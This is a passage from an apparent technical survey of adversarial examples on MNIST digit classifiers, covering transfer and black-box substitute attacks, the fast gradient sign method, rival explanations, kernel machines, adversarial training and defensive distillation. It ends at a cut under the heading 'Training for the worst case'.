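The rates varied widely between different types of model. A linear SVM misread 91.43% of the digits altered for a softmax regression, and a decision tree misread 87.42% of them, while the lowest rate for a convolutional network was 0.82%. Overall, the convolutional network was the hardest to fool and the decision tree the easiest. A decision tree checks one pixel at a time against a threshold, so changing every pixel by 0.25 might mislead it even if the direction of the change was unrelated to any shared weights. Ruling this out would require a comparison with random changes of equal size, like the one made in 2013.

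Averaging several networks does not remove the shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds and combined their answers. With ε = 0.25, the combined networks misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve together and 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one of them.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes do without a model altogether. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and moved each test digit an L2 distance of 4 along it towards the other class. Some of the images showed a faint ghost of the other digit, but the correct answer was still obvious. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, accuracy fell as follows:

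| Model | Original digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four models must therefore have relied to some extent on the difference between the averages, though the convolutional network relied on it least. This supports the idea of a shared direction and traces it to the data.

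*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers an explanation that does not depend on linearity. It argues that data contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small change to the input can reverse. Models trained on separate samples learn many of the same patterns, so a change that exploits them in one model also fools others. The experiment with average digits fits both explanations.

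### Attacking a hosted classifier through a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack classifiers running on other companies' computers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network and kept its design and weights hidden. The resulting classifier was 94.97% accurate. The team could submit an image and receive a label, but no probabilities. The attack worked like this:

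1. Collect a few images of digits.
2. Ask the hosted classifier to label them.
3. Train a substitute network on those labels.
4. For each image, use the substitute's gradient to find how each pixel affects the score for the assigned label, and make a copy with every pixel moved by 0.1 in the direction given by the sign. This doubles the collection.
5. Return to step 2 with the larger collection, and stop after six doublings.
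6. Alter test digits with the fast gradient sign method to fool the substitute, and submit them to the hosted classifier.

Step 4 concentrates the queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, which helps the substitute learn the target's decision boundaries. The team first tried random noise as queries, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it.

The researchers ran the attack once starting with 150 images from the MNIST test set and once starting with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They later attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using softmax regressions as substitutes and doubling the substitutes' training set only three times. All results below are for ε = 0.3.

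| Hosted classifier | Starting images | Queries | Altered digits misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 from MNIST | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 drawn by hand | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 from MNIST | 800 | 88.94% |

(For MetaMind, the paper gives only the figure of 6,400, which is 100 doubled six times. The same rule gives 9,600 for the 150 MNIST images.)

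The substitutes classified digits poorly. The one that started from hand-drawn digits got only 67% of the MNIST test set right, and the other got 81.2%. The size of the change again mattered more than the substitute's design. Against a target trained on the team's own machine, nine substitute architectures had transfer rates between 43% and 76% at ε = 0.4, and the three without convolutional layers did worst. Altered digits made with one substitute fooled the same target 22% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5.

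To explain the success, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the substitutes' input gradients with those of the local target. The signs were strongly correlated, and for one substitute they agreed most often on pixels near the centre of the image, where the ink is. This is direct evidence that the networks had similar sensitivities, but it doesn't show that independently trained networks would be as similar, because the substitutes had learned from the target's labels.

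The hosted classifiers were also easy to fool. They misread 5% to 8% of unaltered digits, far more than the best networks of 1998. Amazon's was a softmax regression, like the substitute that fooled it most often. An ε of 0.3 changes pixels by almost a third of the range from white to black. A person would notice this, although the team judged that the digits remained readable. The attack still showed that hiding a model's weights and probabilities is not enough to protect it.

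### When transfer fails

Two models can both be easy to fool without being fooled by the same changes. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with modified images of 3s and 7s. On the original images, more than 60% of digits altered by an L2 distance of 4 transferred between a linear model and a quadratic one, which also uses products of pairs of pixels. The team then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3, so that the product of these pixels identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model came to depend on this product, while the linear model, which uses only a weighted sum of pixels, could not use it. Small changes still fooled each model, but they no longer transferred between the two.

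Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied how the data determine whether separately trained networks end up alike. They trained small networks on artificial inputs to pick the class with the most evidence, and gave them fewer hidden units than classes. With seven classes and two hidden units, for example, the network has to represent the classes as seven directions in a plane, which can't all be perpendicular. Evidence for one class therefore also affects the scores of others, and an attack can exploit this interference.

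How similarly two networks arranged these directions depended on correlations in the data:

- When the inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the classes occurred in fixed pairs, 33% transferred.
- When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

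Stevinson and colleagues also proved that if two arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection, the same change to the input is the best attack on both networks. In classifiers of colour photographs, they found that the pattern of interference was similar across random seeds, but the transfer rates above come from the artificial task. The digit networks of 2013 had at least 100 units in their last hidden layer for only ten classes, so the classes did not have to overlap in this way. However, weight decay can cause a similar overlap in wide networks. Stevinson and colleagues present interference as one sufficient cause of adversarial examples among several.

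A larger change does not always transfer better. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten photograph classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Raising the L-infinity budget from 0.25 to 1.0 made attacks more successful on the networks they were designed for, but not on the others. These budgets were all large, so the result does not conflict with the sharp rise in transfer found in 2013, where the changes started from the smallest that worked.

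A low transfer rate is also only weak evidence that a model is safe. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) measured a rate of only 0.6% between one pair of its eight classifiers, yet none of the eight was completely robust to transferred examples. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that the rate depended heavily on what the two models shared, including their underlying network, pretraining and training data. A detector that resists examples made for one model may therefore fail on examples made for a more similar model.

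## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation, 2014

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples might sit in rare pockets created by the complicated shape of a deep network's decision boundary. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued almost the opposite, that networks fail because they behave too much like linear classifiers. This would explain why, in the 2013 experiments, changes of about the same size fooled both the sigmoid networks and softmax regression, which has no hidden layers. It also led them to an attack that needs only one gradient calculation.

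### Small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier that separates two digits with the score w·x + b. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score by w·η, the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its weight. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, which is an L-infinity budget. A pixel with a positive weight raises the score most if it goes up by the full ε, and a pixel with a negative weight does so if it goes down by ε. The most effective perturbation is therefore

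η = ε × sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces each weight by +1 or −1. It raises the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|) = ε‖w‖₁.

To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign. No other change within the budget moves the score further.

Suppose that all 784 weights have the same size m, some positive and some negative, and that ε is 0.25. If each pixel's change has the same sign as its weight, each contributes 0.25m and the score moves by 784 × 0.25m = 196m. If the signs are instead chosen by coin toss, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √784 × 0.25m = 7m. The first perturbation moves the score 28 times as far, although both have the same L-infinity norm and L2 length. Random changes with ε at 0.25 would almost never push a digit across a boundary 50m away, but changes matched to the weights would do so with ε at only 0.064.

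The factor of 28 is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to steganography, hiding a message inside an ordinary picture, because a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger.

(An attacker who must produce a valid image loses part of this effect, because a blank pixel can't get any lighter and a fully inked one can't get any darker. If the signs of the weights have nothing to do with where the ink is, about half the pixels can't move the way the attacker wants, and the score moves by about 98m.)

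### From weighted sums to networks

The output of a network with hidden layers is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but over a short distance its loss behaves roughly like one. If g is the input gradient, then

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g·η.

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same argument gives η = ε × sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct digit.
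2. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss for each pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Add ε to every pixel with a positive sign and subtract ε from every pixel with a negative one.

The 2013 search had to solve an optimisation problem many times for each digit, while the fast gradient sign method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Taking the sign also discards the size of the gradient, so tiny gradients from a very confident network don't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds them to zero.

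The approximation holds only for small changes, and 0.25 is a large step to base on a single gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the method to work anyway, because engineers design networks to be nearly linear so that they are easier to train. Rectified and maxout units are piecewise linear, and engineers usually set up even sigmoid networks so that most units stay in the nearly linear middle of the S-curve.

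### Results at a budget of 0.25

The table gives the main results on MNIST, all obtained with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. Some of these models were included to test rival explanations.

| Model | Error on altered digits | Average confidence on the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s only | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
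| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | 91.1% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Logistic regression is the two-class version of softmax regression, and it had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits. With only two classes and a linear score, the fast gradient sign method is exact, so the 99% error rate is the true worst case for this budget. The method adds the same pattern of lighter and darker pixels to every 3 and the reverse pattern to every 7. The classifier separated the two digits well, but nearly all the images must have had scores within 0.25‖w‖₁ of the boundary.

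The method is only approximate for the maxout network, so a stronger attack might push the error rate above 89.4%. The network made its mistakes with higher confidence than softmax regression did.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for their linear explanation. This success does show that the gradient at the original digit remains a useful guide for a considerable distance. But the loss doesn't have to rise in a straight line for a single step to produce an error. It could also curve upwards, or rise and level off.

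### Is 0.25 a small change?

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" makes a general argument about changes smaller than the precision of the image, which is 1/255 for 8-bit pixels. Its example on photographs nearly fits that argument. The method changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, with ε = 0.007, which is about one step of an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's input scale. On digits, ε was 0.25, or about 64 of the 255 steps, so the argument doesn't apply.

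In a footnote, they gave a separate reason for MNIST. Because its images are essentially binary, a classifier should handle changes within a range 0.5 wide, from −0.25 to +0.25. They added that people read such images without difficulty, but reported no test of this.

Because each pixel changes by at most 0.25, a blank pixel ends up no higher than 0.25 and a fully inked one no lower than 0.75. Rounding every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 therefore exactly recovers those that were pure black or white. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes may round to the wrong value, since one that starts at 0.4 can end anywhere between 0.15 and 0.65. Most of the information that identifies the digit is still there, so a classifier that answers wrongly has made a real mistake.

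Even so, the change isn't small in any other sense. If the attacker darkens the background and lightens the strokes, the contrast between them falls by half. The L2 length of the change is 0.25 × 28 = 7, about four times the average distance at which the two sigmoid networks of 2013 failed, and about the same as erasing 50 fully inked pixels. The results at 0.25 show that a classifier can fail on a digit that remains legible, but they are much weaker evidence about changes that a reader would not notice.

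### Generative models and ensembles

A rival explanation was that standard classifiers learn only to tell the digits apart, not what digits look like. Nguyen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for images of static. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by giving altered digits to a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that classifies digits directly with an error of 0.88%. They chose it because they could compute gradients through its whole procedure and did not have to add a separate classifier, which might itself be the weak point.

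The attack raised the generatively trained model's error to 97.5%, higher than the maxout network's. Generative training is therefore not enough by itself to resist the attack, though the paper acknowledges that some other form of it might still help.

Averaging several networks did not remove the weakness. Twelve maxout networks combined had a slightly higher error than the single one in the table. This result contradicts a second idea, that each network has its own quirks, which averaging would cancel out.

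### A direction instead of a pocket

In a linear model, what matters is the direction in which an attacker changes the image. Once the image has crossed the boundary, moving it further the same way raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the attacker would have to hit an exact spot.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved one test digit, a 4, back and forth along its fast gradient sign direction and plotted the maxout network's ten scores before softmax. The curves consisted of visibly straight pieces. The network classified the digit correctly only in a narrow band around the original image, and beyond this band its wrong answers were stable over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, the network would have alternated between right and wrong answers along this line.

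They concluded that a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough ε. Half of all directions have a positive dot product, but the ε required can be very large. In the example with equal weights, a typical random pattern that happened to raise the score would need an ε of 7 to raise it as much as the chosen pattern does, far outside the range of valid pixels. The plot covers only one digit and one direction, so it doesn't show how wide the region of error is in other directions.

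In November 2026 Paiton and colleagues published a more thorough measurement. They searched for the shortest change that makes a network fail, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on, always keeping the pixels in the valid range. They worked mostly with colour photographs, but in an appendix they repeated the experiments on 500 MNIST digits, 50 of each class.

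The table shows a normally trained digit network's accuracy on digits shifted by a fixed L2 distance along each of the first four directions. The network's accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.6%.

| Length of the move | First direction | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 18.3% | 47.9% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 4.1% |

At a length of 4, the network failed on nearly every digit along all four directions, which makes it unlikely that the misclassified inputs are isolated points. However, the regions around digits seem more confined than those around photographs, since the search found at least 50 directions for every photograph but fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the digits.

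The limits on pixel values account for much of this. Nearly every pixel of a digit is close to 0 or 1, so it can change much in only one direction. Paiton and colleagues found that most of the altered digits lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the edge of the valid range. When they tried random combinations of the first six directions, 90% reached the boundary only after leaving the valid range. The regions of error are thin because pixel values are limited, not for the reason the pocket theory supposed.

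Tramèr and colleagues counted the perpendicular directions that fool digit networks, but their procedure reset any pixel that left the valid range to the nearest valid value, which changes the direction of the perturbation. Paiton and colleagues later checked this on 100 digits and found that no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular. The altered digits still fooled the networks, but the number of independent directions is uncertain.

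### Tilted boundaries

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) accepted that adversarial examples can occur without a complicated decision boundary, but rejected the rest of the linear explanation. They made three objections, the first of which concerned the number of pixels.

The effect of the perturbation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score itself if the weights and pixels keep the same typical values, so the ratio between them doesn't change. To demonstrate this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear SVM on each version. Both SVMs had an error of 2.7%. To make the SVMs misclassify 99% of the digits, the attack needed an L2 distance of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The average change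 per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the altered digits looked much the same, so having about fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

This is a good objection to the claim that high dimension brings the boundary close. It doesn't undermine the comparison with random noise, because on the larger images a chosen change moves the score 200 times as far as a random one of the same length, up from 28 times. The number of pixels explains why random noise is so harmless compared with a chosen change, but it doesn't explain why the chosen change can be small.

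Next, Tanay and Griffin built a linear classifier for 10,000-pixel images that has no adversarial examples. In their invented task, the left half of each image is random noise and the right half is completely black or completely white. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and give equal weight to every pixel on the right. The only efficient way to change its answer is to turn the right half grey. At the decision boundary, that half is midway between black and white, and a person would be undecided too. At ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method would not change any of the classifier's answers.

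The example is very artificial, as they admitted, but it contradicts the 2014 paper's claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. It is consistent with the paper's weaker claim that a linear model can have them if it has enough inputs.

The last objection was that linear models of digits and deep networks for photographs fail in different ways. The perturbation for a deep network is invisible in the photograph and looks like fine random texture, while the one for a linear model of 3s and 7s is easy to see and consists of broad light and dark patches. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that a person would not readily connect the digit perturbation with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Tanay and Griffin thought it looked roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, which is a sensible pattern for a linear classifier to use.

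But this comparison changes both the model and the images. In the 2013 experiments, which all used the same digits, adding hidden layers made little difference to the size of the change needed to fool the classifier. So part of the contrast Tanay and Griffin describe comes from the difference between digits and photographs. They showed that image size can't account for it, but photographs also differ from digits in texture, colour and number of classes.

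Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For example, every MNIST digit is blank in the corners. A classifier could put a large weight on a corner pixel without changing its answer for any digit in the test set, but an attacker could then change the answer by adding ink there. Ordinary training would not remove such a weight, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the pixel's value. If the pixel is always blank, the weight stays at its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it.

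Tanay and Griffin describe this as tilting the boundary. They start with a boundary midway between the average images of the two classes, at right angles to the line joining them, and rotate it towards a direction in which the data barely vary. Almost every image stays on the same side, but the boundary comes closer to all of them. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in the useful direction and one millionth in the other. Rotating the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2% of the images, but it cuts the distance from a typical image to the boundary to about a sixth.

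Some tilt may be worthwhile because it lets the classifier use faint but genuine evidence and make fewer errors. Any further tilt gains nothing, and Tanay and Griffin treat it as overfitting. In their SVM experiments, strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, moved the boundary back towards the midpoint between the averages, while weak regularisation allowed the tilt that produces the most damaging adversarial examples. Similarly, the softmax regressions of 2013 were harder to fool when they had heavier weight decay.

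The tilting explanation also fits the 2013 transfer results. If a network overfits along directions that depend on its training images, networks trained on the same images should share more weaknesses than networks trained on different halves of MNIST, and they did. However, the mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and a deep network's boundary need not tilt in any single direction. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to networks by conjecturing that adversarial training, which uses altered images, removes the tilt.

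For a linear classifier, the two accounts agree on every measurement, including that the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the size of the weights. They disagree about why the weights are so large relative to the scores, and about whether better training could correct this without giving up linear models. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) lists both among several hypotheses and reports that none is generally accepted.

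### How linear are the networks?

A network of rectified units is exactly linear within regions of image space and bends wherever a unit switches on or off, so researchers can test how far the linear explanation's central assumption holds. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) describe an algorithm that finds every bend along a straight line between two images. It goes through the layers in order and computes the points on the line where any unit's sum crosses zero.

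Sotoudeh and Thakur found that, on networks for digits and for colour photographs, a line in the fast gradient sign direction crossed more bends than lines in random directions. It should have crossed few if networks were unusually linear in the directions that attackers use, so they concluded that they had falsified the core assumption of the linear explanation.

Counting bends doesn't show how sharp they are. The scores that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted for the 4 also had bends, yet the wrong answers were stable. The result counts against a strict version of the explanation, in which the network is close to a single weighted sum all the way from the original digit to the altered one. An attacker only needs the loss to keep rising, which is a much weaker condition.

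If too much linearity causes the failures, networks that resist attack should be less linear, but two studies found signs of the opposite. Sotoudeh and Thakur found less bending in networks trained for provable robustness. Paiton and colleagues found, mainly on colour photographs, that adversarial training made decision boundaries flatter.

A remark in the 2014 paper helps to resolve this. A single weighted sum has the same slope everywhere, so it can't be constant near each training image and still produce different outputs for different images. A network with hidden layers can be nearly flat around each digit and change mostly in between. Close to a digit, such a network would look very linear but have a gentle slope. For an attack, how steep the scores are near a digit, compared with the gap between them, matters more than whether they follow a straight line.

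*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tried to vary linearity directly by training MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay. Each network had two hidden layers of 200 rectified units and was attacked with the fast gradient sign method. Stronger decay clearly reduced the networks' confidence in their mistakes, but the accuracy results did not show that linearity caused the errors. Smaller weights would lower the confidence anyway, since they bring the ten scores closer together before softmax, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of linearity from that of weight size.

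### Models that respond to closeness

If linearity makes classifiers vulnerable, an RBF network should resist attack, because its confidence falls with distance from its stored centres. In a 2014 test, a shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

The confidence can be this low because the RBF network, unlike one with softmax, gives each digit a separate probability. A system that rejects images with low confidence could therefore have caught many of the mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks naturally immune in this limited sense.

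The attack made the test easier to pass because it aimed to raise the loss for the correct digit, which can be done by moving the image away from the correct centre. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would move the image towards the centre of another digit, much as the mimicry term of 2013 pulled a 3 towards real 7s. The 2014 paper doesn't report such an attack.

The RBF network was also a poor classifier, because its units can't recognise a digit that has moved or changed shape much. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to overcome this with deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error even on its training images. They suspected that the linearity that makes a model easy to train also makes it easy to fool.

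Kernel machines offer a way to test this. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, published in November, compared them with neural networks on several datasets. A kernel machine compares a new image with every training image and adds up the results:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

The Laplacian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), equals 1 when the two images are identical and decreases as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by σ. The model's output is strongly nonlinear in the pixels but linear in the coefficients α. With a squared-error loss, training therefore means solving a set of linear equations, so a model can be very nonlinear in its input and still be easy to train.

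The digits came from QMNIST, a later reconstruction and extension of MNIST. The table gives accuracy under gradient attacks that take many small steps within an L-infinity limit. None of these models was trained to resist attacks.

| Budget (ε) | LeNet-5 | WideResNet | Laplacian kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 8/255 (0.03) | 96.4% | 98.3% | 96.5% |
| 20/255 (0.08) | 79.7% | 75.9% | 89.6% |
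| 32/255 (0.13) | 35.5% | 1.7% | 61.8% |

WideResNet, a much larger convolutional network, was the most accurate on unaltered digits and the least accurate at the largest budget shown here. The kernel machine was less than one percentage point less accurate than LeNet-5 on unaltered digits and 26 points more accurate at a budget of 32/255. Kernel machines trained with a logistic loss did best at large budgets. Yadav and colleagues also estimated the smallest change that would cause a misclassification for each of 479 digits. For the median digit, fooling a kernel machine trained with a logistic loss took a larger change than fooling either of two adversarially trained networks.

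These results support the idea that models based on closeness resist small changes better, and they weaken the claim that such models must be hard to train or inaccurate. Kernel machines are still vulnerable, since more than a third of the digits were misclassified at half the budget of the 2014 experiments. The largest budget that Yadav and colleagues tried was 55/255, or 0.216, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 55.4% error of the old RBF network. Yadav and colleagues also left the confidence of the mistakes for future work, so the most distinctive claim about RBF networks remains untested on these models.

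The kernel machines may also be weaker than they look. Biggio and colleagues had found in 2013 that flat regions can stop a gradient attack before it reaches a successful change. Yadav and colleagues checked for this with a second attack, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at slightly altered images. It did less damage than the first, leaving the Laplacian kernel machine with 89.2% accuracy at 32/255, compared with 61.8% under the first attack. They took this as evidence that the gradients were not misleading. But the second attack estimates the slope from changes of at most 0.001 per pixel, so it would also make little progress where the score is flat. An attack that starts from an image of another digit, or is drawn towards one, would be a more demanding test.

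## Training digit networks to resist small changes

The kernel machines of 2026 resist small changes because of how they compute a score. Most researchers have instead kept the ordinary network and changed its training. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images but does not prevent it from rising steeply on images that differ slightly from them, so these methods also take those nearby images into account.

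### A penalty on the input gradient

Researchers were training networks to resist small changes before the term "adversarial example" existed. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) trained networks so that a small change in the input would cause only a small change in the output. They expected such a network to read new characters better, and reported that it did. They did not have attackers in mind. They followed this with a journal article, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992).

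Their method adds a term to the loss that depends on the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. In its simplest form, training minimises

loss(x, y) + λ × ‖g‖²,

where g is the input gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This takes two rounds of backpropagation, hence the name. The first finds g, and the second finds how the length of g depends on each weight.

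A tiny perturbation η raises the loss by about g·η, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so an attacker gains less when g is short. But the penalty on g applies only at the training images, and the loss can be flat there and steep a little further out. Training could also reduce the penalty just by making all the scores larger, without moving any decision boundary, because with softmax g shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident. Gu and Rigazio revived this kind of penalty in 2014, this time as a defence against attacks.

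### Training on altered digits

Szegedy and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2013 by mixing a pool of adversarial examples with the ordinary training images. They continually replaced part of the pool as the network changed. A sigmoid network with two hidden layers of 100 units each reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the same network with weight decay alone. They got the best results by altering the outputs of the hidden layers rather than the pixels. The test used unaltered digits, so it didn't measure whether the network had become harder to fool.

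The L-BFGS search made this approach slow. At more than two seconds per digit, altering all 60,000 training digits once would take over 33 hours, and the altered digits become outdated as the network's weights change.

With the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues could afford to attack every image each time the network saw it. They trained a maxout network to minimise

½ × loss(x, y) + ½ × loss(x + ε × sign(g), y),

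with ε at 0.25 and g computed from the current weights. This is adversarial training in its modern form.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the effect is easy to write down. The worst perturbation within the budget lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so training minimises

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)).

The robust SVM of 2006 has the same structure, with the contributions of the K most valuable pixels in place of ε‖w‖₁. The formula also resembles L1 weight decay, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. But ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss and stops mattering for an image once its margin is large enough, whereas weight decay applies whatever the margin. Weight decay therefore overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and the overestimate is larger in deeper networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained successfully with ε at 0.25, but an L1 weight decay of only 0.0025 on the first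 layer left their network stuck at more than 5% error on its training images.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trained two more maxout networks on digits with random noise, to test whether training on any change of the same size would make a network resistant. The table gives each network's error under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25.

| Training images | Error under attack | Average confidence on the mistakes |
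|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Each pixel moved up or down by ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Each pixel moved by a random amount up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Unaltered and adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise hardly helped, because random changes rarely produce a difficult image. Adversarial training picks out the difficult ones.

The 17.9% error rate is probably too low. In the paper's transfer tests, digits altered to fool the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, compared with 17.9% for digits altered using the trained network's own gradient. An attack that found the worst change for each digit within the budget would cause at least as many errors as one borrowed from another model. The fast gradient sign method therefore missed some successful changes, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

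Adversarial training also made the network slightly better at reading ordinary digits, reducing its test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the hidden layers from 240 to 1,600 units. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error on held-out digits soon levelled off, but its error on altered held-out digits kept changing, so they used the error on altered digits to decide when to stop training. Five runs gave an average test error of 0.782%. This was the best published result for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

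### Changing a few pixels completely

Training a network against faint changes to every pixel does not expose it to large changes to a few pixels. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) developed an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and tested it on an undefended version of LeNet. They aimed to change as few pixels as possible (an L0 measure) and allowed each chosen pixel to change to full ink.

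The attack uses the slope of each of the ten outputs with respect to each pixel, 7,840 numbers in all, where the input gradient has only 784. They show which pixels would raise the output for a chosen digit and lower the others:

1. Choose the digit t that the network should answer.
2. For each pair of pixels, add up their slopes for output t. Call the result A.
3. Add up the same two pixels' slopes for the other nine outputs. Call the result B.
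4. Among the pairs with A above zero and B below zero, pick the one with the largest A × |B|, and turn both pixels fully black.
5. Recompute the slopes and repeat until the network answers t or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

Single pixels seldom meet both conditions in step 4. In an example from the paper, one pixel has slopes of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the rest, and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they give 4.5 and −5.9. (The example only makes sense for scores before softmax. Probabilities add up to 1, so after softmax B would always be exactly −A.)

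The attack produced the chosen wrong answer in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784. Each altered digit took less than a second to make. Papernot and colleagues printed examples with between 2 and 108 changed pixels. The black specks are easy to see, but people still read the digits correctly, so the network's answers were wrong. Changing 32 pixels can give an L2 distance of 5.7, more than three times the distance at which the sigmoid networks of 2013 failed.

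The team also started the attack from a blank image. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result was clearly recognisable as the target digit, unlike the static that other searches had produced. When an attack can only add full ink, some of the most effective places to put it seem to be where the digit's strokes belong.

### Why defensive distillation failed

Papernot and several of the same colleagues proposed a defence called defensive distillation, which trains one network to imitate another. It relies on a version of softmax with a temperature T:

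pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + … + exp(z₉/T)).

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For the earlier image of a 3, raising T from 1 to 5 changes the probabilities of "3" and "8" from 0.84 and 0.11 to 0.22 and 0.15. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it assigns to each training image.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels.
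4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The second network can learn from the probabilities that a particular 3 looks a little like an 8, which it can't learn from a plain label. This was meant to make its outputs change more gradually. The results looked excellent, as the success rate of the few-pixel attack on digits fell from about 95% to less than 0.5%.

The fall came from step 4. To give a confident answer at a temperature of 100, a network needs scores about 100 times larger than usual, and in use it no longer divides them by 100. Suppose the scores are 500 for "3", 300 for "8" and 0 for the rest. Softmax should give "8" a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. This is too small for the usual 32-bit format, so rounding reduces the slopes to zero, as it did in the ballot classifier of 2025.

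Dividing all ten scores by 100 restores the slopes without changing any answers, because the largest score is still the largest. The inflated scores had kept the attack from finding the boundaries but hadn't moved them farther from the digits. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner computed their attacks from the scores before softmax and succeeded in 100% of attempts on both distilled and ordinary networks.

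Other defences still use distillation as a component. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, use it at temperatures of about 1 to 5 to train a group of networks, and add random noise to the input to make gradients harder to follow. They acknowledge that hidden gradients give a false sense of security, so they also use randomised smoothing to provide a separate guarantee. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the vote to calculate a size below which no change can alter the answer.

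### Training for the worst case

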